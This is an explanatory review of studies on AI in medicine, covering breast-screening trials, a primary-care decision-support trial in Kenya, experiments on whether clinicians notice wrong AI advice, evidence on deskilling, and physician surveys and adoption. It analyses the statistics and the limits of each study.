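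Radiologists will probably find some of these cancers at the next screening round, perhaps when they are harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer, known as overdiagnosis, exposes a woman to treatment she does not need, yet it raises measured sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. The types of cancer found in MASAI are reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

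In MASAI, one radiologist with this AI, plus a second radiologist for the riskiest tenth of mammograms, did at least as well as two radiologists. The trial cannot show which part of this arrangement helped. The AI's marks may have drawn attention to cancers that a radiologist would have missed, or its scores may have made radiologists look harder at risky mammograms. No group had AI alone, so the trial also cannot show whether radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone.

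### Routine use in Germany

In MASAI, all the mammograms came from one make of machine, and most of the radiologists read more than 5,000 a year. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study in more varied settings. PRAIM covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites, with machines from five manufacturers.

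In German screening, two radiologists still read each mammogram, and one or both could use the AI. The software tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Like the alerts at Penda Health, this one appeared after the clinician had made a judgement.

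Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women, though that difference could be due to chance.

These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This put a disproportionate share of cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data. Before this correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the estimated benefit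 comes from the adjustment. Several alternative methods gave similar results, and MASAI, which had a stronger design, supports the same conclusion.

PRAIM also recorded how radiologists responded to the AI's safety-net alerts. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those 204 diagnoses made up about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

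Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms for further discussion even though the AI had tagged them as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three per cancer found through the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged mammograms. Screening would have missed those 20 cancers, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

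Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was small and could have been due to chance. PRAIM had not yet reported interval cancer rates, which would help show how many of the extra detections prevented a later, more dangerous diagnosis.

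### Primary care in Kenya

Mammograms are used mainly to check for breast cancer, but primary care clinicians see fevers, rashes, injuries and chronic diseases in the same morning, and any benefit from AI has to show up across all of them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI Consult, the GPT-4o tool that checks the record as clinicians at Penda Health type.

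The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days, and two family physicians judged each reported problem. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew whether the clinician had used AI.

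Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be a large benefit, no effect or a small harm.

The reversal most likely happened because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The researchers assigned clinicians at random without balancing the groups within each clinic. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the comparison group's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of the AI group's patients and 13% of the comparison group's. If more of the AI group's patients attended clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw figures would make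 AI look worse than it was.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attend Clinic B, where failures are more common. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each had too few patients to be informative alone. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but the evidence for a benefit is still weak.

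The evidence on clinicians' decisions was much stronger. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, again without knowing who had used AI. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 for the treatment plan.

Part of this improvement may be in how the records were written, because clinicians could copy GPT-4o's suggestions into them and the panel was sometimes rating that text. When the researchers counted specific actions, they found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. But some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real change. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

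### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, together about 92%. It was neutral about 40 cases, and rated the advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 and plainly unsafe and inappropriate in 11.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 (57.3%) and did not follow it in 232 (23.2%). The panel considered their choice justified in only 284 cases (28.4%). Clinicians rejected 232 alerts outright, so they must have fully or partly followed the advice in at least 484 of the 716 cases where their choice was unjustified. Partial compliance was probably the most common problem. For example, a clinician might order the test that the AI recommended but still prescribe an antibiotic that it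 had advised against.

This looks like under-reliance on a large scale. Clinicians did not fully follow the advice in at least 723 of the 918 alerts where it was good. Some may have had reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. The 92% is the share of red alerts with good advice, so it does not account for problems that the AI failed to flag.

Before the trial, Korom and colleagues studied the AI tool in 39,849 visits at Penda between January and April 2025. Physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had access to the tool. For visits in the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

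During the first month, the AI's final check still showed a red alert in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the AI ran silently and clinicians saw no alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their record on red alerts compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group during the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the alerts faster during the first month.

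The later trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to use the tool, which may help explain why they fully followed so few alerts. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool before. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool came to make fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared, so the comparison group may have benefited from habits learned earlier.

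The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Both found better decisions in the written records when clinicians used AI, but neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the earlier study's follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The trial has stronger evidence on outcomes because it lost track of very few patients. It was also more independent of the model's developer, OpenAI, which funded the earlier study, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

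### How rare this evidence is

Few studies of medical AI follow patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, which were classified with the help of LLMs. Of these, 1,704 set exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials, or about one in 240 of all the studies reviewed.

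Research on clinicians working with AI of any kind has a similar gap. Strong and colleagues found that studies usually measured only the decision, such as whether the diagnosis was correct or how long it took. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning, where one would most expect researchers to track patients' health, only four defined success by clinical outcomes such as asthma attacks or deaths.

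Breast screening has more evidence than most fields, but still not much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found eight studies that compared cancer detection with and without AI in the reading process. Only three were randomised trials or prospective studies with a paired design. The reviewers combined those three but advised against using the result because the studies addressed different questions. For example, one tested AI as a replacement for a second radiologist, and another as an aid to a single reader.

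### Why better decisions may not show up as better outcomes

Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, says in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply that reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of Penda's visits without AI, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial.

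If every treatment failure resulted from such an error and the AI prevented 13% of them, in line with the earlier study, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. The trial's designers chose the number of patients to detect a much larger fall, from 20 to 10. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR for *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's results therefore make a very large benefit unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one that would matter across millions of visits.

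Some benefits also come too late to be measured in a trial. NPR describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so Njeri listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If Njeri had sent him home and the cold had passed, a caller 14 days later might well have recorded a successful treatment. In breast screening the delay is longer, because earlier detection can take many years to reduce deaths.

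An AI alert that improves the diagnosis of high blood pressure can prevent strokes only if patients then get the care they need. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 132 adults, but only 23 of them started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 diagnosed without AI. Some of those who did not start treatment may have needed a second reading or a change of diet first.

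The low uptake of the alerts would have diluted any effect further. If full compliance with the AI's advice would prevent 30% of treatment failures, but clinicians comply in only a fifth of the relevant cases, the reduction is about 6%, plus whatever partial compliance achieves. The Kenyan trial measured AI Consult's effect on patients when clinicians were free to disregard it and had no special encouragement to use it. It is still unknown how patients would have fared if clinicians had acted on all 918 alerts that the panel endorsed.

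## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

At Penda Health, physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42. That is reassuring for patients, but 42 cases are too few to show how clinicians respond to bad advice. Researchers who study this usually give clinicians cases with known answers, make some of the AI's advice wrong on purpose and measure how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice.

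The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison. Suppose physicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly without AI, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice is then 30 points lower than with correct advice, but only 10 points lower than with no advice. Only those 10 points are over-reliance, because the other 20 come from cases that the physicians would have got wrong on their own. Some of the best-known experiments have no results for physicians working without AI, so they can measure only the larger gap.

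### False advice on mammograms and chest X-rays

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as an AI system's. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

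The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists did not rate any mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show exactly how many they misrated because of the false suggestions. But radiologists in training would surely get more than 20% right on their own, so over-reliance probably caused much of the drop. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a reason for further research, not as proof of what happens in clinics.

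Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy in a vignette study published in JAMA the same year. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, using case notes and a chest X-ray. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by about 11. One of these models diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

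Some of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. For the biased models, these maps highlighted features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician might have spotted the fault. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points with the maps. That was 2 points less than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Physicians may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by the researchers behind an earlier experiment, reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. In that experiment, they labelled some advice on chest X-rays as coming from AI and some as from a radiologist. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy under either label.

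### Physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether understanding how LLMs fail helps physicians catch more of the models' mistakes. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had each completed 20 hours of AI training. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the training covered how LLMs work, how to spot errors and how to keep an independent judgement.

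Each physician worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Physicians with error-free suggestions scored about 85%, and those with planted errors scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, physicians lost about 28 points on the three cases with errors.

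No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of this loss probably came from not having good advice rather than from being misled. A physician who could not solve a case alone would score worse with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one, even without abandoning a correct answer. There was also no untrained group, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but the training may still have reduced the harm.

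### When a reliable system starts to fail

Hospitals also count on clinicians to notice when an AI system that used to work well develops a fault. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a fault in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

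The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block onwards, participants overruled the AI's errors often enough to do better than the AI, but not often enough to match people working without it.

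The researchers expected participants who judged first to be better at rejecting wrong advice, but they were not. The two groups performed about equally well over the whole experiment, and in the last block those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects against a failing system.

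Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged first also lost confidence in their own unaided answers before their trust in the AI fell, even though those answers remained just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led them to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI.

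This self-doubt is understandable, because the published procedure includes no step at which participants learned the correct answers. They had to judge the AI mainly by how often they disagreed with it. Someone who classified three-quarters of the recordings correctly, with errors independent of the AI's, would on average disagree with it on 3 of the 10 recordings in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the fourth. A rise from 3 disagreements to 5 could easily look like a run of difficult recordings. The jump in the fourth block is easier to notice, but the experiment was nearly over by then.

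The laboratory setting could bias the result in either direction. Specialists in a clinic might do better, because participants could not examine the patient and only about one in nine worked in cardiology. But participants had a quiet room and a single task, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, a drop few real systems would show. A slower decline in a busy clinic could be harder to detect.

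### When patients' results contradict the AI

Physicians can also discover that an AI is wrong by seeing whether their patients recover. Across the two online experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

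The AI's classification did not predict which patients would recover. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. After treating all 60 patients, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

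| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and thought it worked better in those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

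The physicians' own decisions made the AI's mistake harder to notice. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. The AI would seem right only because physicians had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To discover the error, they needed to compare recovery among treated patients alone, which averaged 70% under both labels. Because physicians withheld the drug from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients, about seven fewer of those 30 would recover than if all had been treated, compared with fewer than two among the "highly sensitive".

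In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability made a clear difference to how they treated patients. The problem may not be specific to AI, because in an earlier study of members of the public, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern with labels they did not explicitly attribute to AI.

The experiments were artificial in ways that increased the label's influence. The disease was invented, so physicians had no medical knowledge to weigh against the label, and nobody told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. In practice, a doctor would know the patient's history and might have read trials of the drug. But doctors rarely see 60 similar patients in a row with an immediate result for each, so they would find it much harder to gather evidence against a real AI system.

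### Physicians who held steady

Physicians seemed much harder to mislead in a study of skin diagnosis by Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). The study, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. A preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), gives the detailed results.

Each participant looked at 12 photographs. Laypeople decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, with an AI that was correct on 10 of the 12. Physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses, with an AI that was correct on an average of 9.5 of the 12. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.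 GPT-4V had to justify the AI's diagnosis even when the diagnosis was wrong, so it sometimes produced fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses.

These written explanations misled laypeople, whose accuracy rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by 21 when it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, it rose by 9 points and fell by 15. Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw. Across all the photographs, AI help raised the accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses from 11.5% to 33%.

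In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, lead author Orson Xu attributes the difference to how people use an explanation. Experts can test it against what they already know. For someone with less experience, Xu says, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they would have correctly diagnosed 11.5% of the cases the AI got wrong on their own, wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. The laypeople started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have dropped much more. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no loss of accuracy, despite having followed bad advice.

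A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task provides some support for the role of expertise, but has a related weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong, and found more of them among the students. Each participant saw only two or three such cases. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time. Many participants could therefore count as deferential simply because the cases were difficult.

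Even in this study, physicians' resistance varied with the conditions. Among those who received written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first than when physicians judged first. Both groups faced equally difficult cases, so difficulty alone would not explain the gap. Contrary to the heart-sound study, this result suggests that judging first can help, although the order made no clear difference to the physicians' final accuracy.

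### What could explain the difference

Whether clinicians notice AI errors depends partly on their expertise. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed false suggestions less often than the least experienced. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students and found that explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, much as they did for laypeople in the skin study.

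But general medical experience is not enough. Even the most experienced radiologists did far worse with false suggestions than with correct ones. The physicians who treated fictitious patients had practised for more than ten years on average and still followed the AI's labels. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study either, but that study included only 11 experienced physicians and could have missed a difference. Clinicians probably need to know enough about the specific case to find the fault in the AI's advice.

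Explanations sometimes help, but they do not reliably supply that knowledge. Strong and colleagues describe an experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In the skin study, written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians were most accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis with no explanation. However, the 8-point difference in accuracy between no explanation and written explanations could be due to chance.

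Some errors are also easier to notice than others. The errors in the skin study were the AI's own, and it performed worst on unusual symptoms or unexpected features in the photograph, which a person may recognise at once. Researchers who plant errors can choose plausible ones, such as a mammogram rating one step too high, which may seem like a reasonable difference of opinion. If real AI errors are more obvious than planted ones, experiments with planted errors exaggerate the danger. But as AI systems improve, the obvious errors may disappear first, leaving those that clinicians are least likely to notice.

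The answer format also affects whether physicians keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. In the nephrology trial, physicians could list three diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own. They almost never dropped a correct diagnosis because of a wrong suggestion. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered exam questions, where accepting the AI's answer meant abandoning their own. They gave up about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. Classifying a heart sound as normal or abnormal also allows only one answer.

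AI errors were far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a clinic. The AI was wrong on about 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and on about half of the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received planted errors, while reviewers at Penda objected to about 4% of red alerts. The most experienced radiologists were 36 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. With that gap, an AI that misreads 300 of 1,000 mammograms would lead to 108 fewer correct ratings than a perfect AI, and one that misreads 42 would lead to 15 fewer.

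However, rare errors may be harder to catch. A clinician who has just seen several mistakes has a reason to check the next answer carefully, but one who has seen 200 correct answers in a row may stop checking. Each error would then be more dangerous than the experiments suggest, even if the total harm is smaller.

Results from routine practice are incomplete. Radiologists in the German breast screening study did not accept every "normal" tag, but nobody can tell how many cancers they missed by trusting the AI until the study reports its interval cancers.

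### Does the ability to notice errors last?

Each of these experiments tested clinicians on a limited set of cases. Over months or years of routine use, clinicians might lose the skills they need to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can raise this rate while in use, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial that Sánchez cites.

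Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), examined how doctors performed without AI once they had become used to it. Four centres in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021 but continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

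In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The extra work may have left doctors more tired or hurried.

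The results with AI strengthen this objection. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Since AI raises detection in randomised trials, this drop suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Deskilling is still possible, because a large enough loss of skill could also have outweighed the AI's help.

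Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they expected the software to mark anything suspicious. That would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but doctors might recover from it quickly. The study did not test whether their detection rates returned to normal after a period without AI.

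It also did not test whether the doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided would probably also find fewer of those that the AI misses, but only if the decline continues while the AI is running. The adenomas that doctors missed without AI may have been mostly ones that it would have marked. To measure any decline in catching the AI's mistakes, researchers would need to compare how many of its misses doctors catch when they first start using it with how many they catch after months of routine use.

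## How far do physicians trust AI, and does their trust match its reliability?

Physicians' opinions of AI have become more favourable. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 76% thought AI tools gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. But only 37% were more excited than concerned about AI, while 40% were equally excited and concerned.

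The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. That figure combines the 72% who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Even 72% is a large rise from 48% of 1,183 respondents in 2024 and 38% of 1,081 in 2023. But physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% used it to assist diagnosis. They also named diagnostic ability as one of the areas where AI would help most, though most of them had not yet used it for diagnosis.

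Physicians attached conditions to their support. To help them adopt AI tools, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Fewer than half considered a recommendation from their leaders or use by other physicians as important. Clear rules on liability were the most popular regulatory measure. Of the physicians surveyed, 85% wanted to be consulted about adopting AI or to be responsible for it, and 92% wanted more training.

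Participation was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may be overrepresented. The trend is also less certain because the 2026 survey offered a longer list of uses and included some incomplete responses. Its questions were about AI in general, so the results cannot show whether physicians' trust in a particular tool matches that tool's reliability.

### Having a tool and using it

Physicians who have a favourable opinion of AI may still not use it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the TRICORDER trial, which randomly assigned 96 UK general practices to receive the stethoscope with training and 109 to continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check the recordings for signs of a weakly pumping heart,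 valve disease or atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes).

The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, whether or not they were examined with the device. The rate was 6% lower in the practices given the device, a difference that could be due to chance (ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of these practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. The trial's 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. Even if each examination was of a different patient, only 1.8% of the people registered at these practices were examined.

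Patients whom clinicians examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised and includes only about half of the examined patients. Clinicians probably used the device when they already suspected heart trouble. Such a large benefit is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If the examined patients would otherwise have accounted for 5% of new diagnoses, multiplying their rate by 2.33 would have raised the practices' total by almost 7%, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is a 2% increase.

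Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes one of the researchers, Mihir Kelshiker, who blames the low use on extra steps in the appointment and poor integration with the practices' record systems. The low use should therefore not be read as distrust. Physicians would still have been wrong to trust the device fully, because two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. A flag was a good reason to order a blood test, but not to make a diagnosis.

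### Radiologists and lung clots

When a hospital builds AI into software that clinicians already use, researchers can observe whether the clinicians accept its output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. A large US health system introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, shows an orange alert and marks the suspicious area. Otherwise the radiologist sees a grey indicator.

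On average, radiologists in the study agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. These rates come from 53,880 scans that the AI also read, signed by 169 radiologists. The full study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, including years before the AI was in use.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But because clots are rare, radiologists could agree with the negative results more often even if they trusted both equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI and a radiologist each detect 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of patients without one. If their errors are independent and neither sees the other's answer, the radiologist will agree with 97% of the AI's negative results and 75% of its positive ones.

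Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, and the rate roughly stabilised after that. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, for example by seeing what happened to patients whose flags they had rejected. Or they may have developed more automation bias and examined flagged scans less critically. Hospital pressure to avoid missed clots could also have reduced rejections.

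The table shows how the consequences for patients would differ under these explanations, assuming that 88 of every 100 flags are correct and that radiologists at first reject all 12 false ones.

| | Real clots rejected | False flags rejected | All rejections | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 of 88 | 12 of 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Second year, after learning | 1 of 88 | 11 of 12 | 12 | 2 |
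| Second year, with more deference to every flag | 7 of 88 | 5 of 12 | 12 | 14 |

In both versions of the second year, radiologists reject 12 flags. They make almost no mistakes if they have learned, but if they only defer to the AI more, they miss fewer clots than before and also treat seven patients who have no clot. Overall accuracy still improves in the second case, so a hospital that tracked only total errors could overlook the growing automation bias.

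To tell the explanations apart, the hospital would need to know which flags were correct. Specialists could re-read a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report. If radiologists had learned from experience, they would reject fewer correct flags but still reject false ones at a high rate, whereas automation bias would lead them to reject fewer of both. The hospital could also hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans to check whether radiologists' unaided readings had changed.

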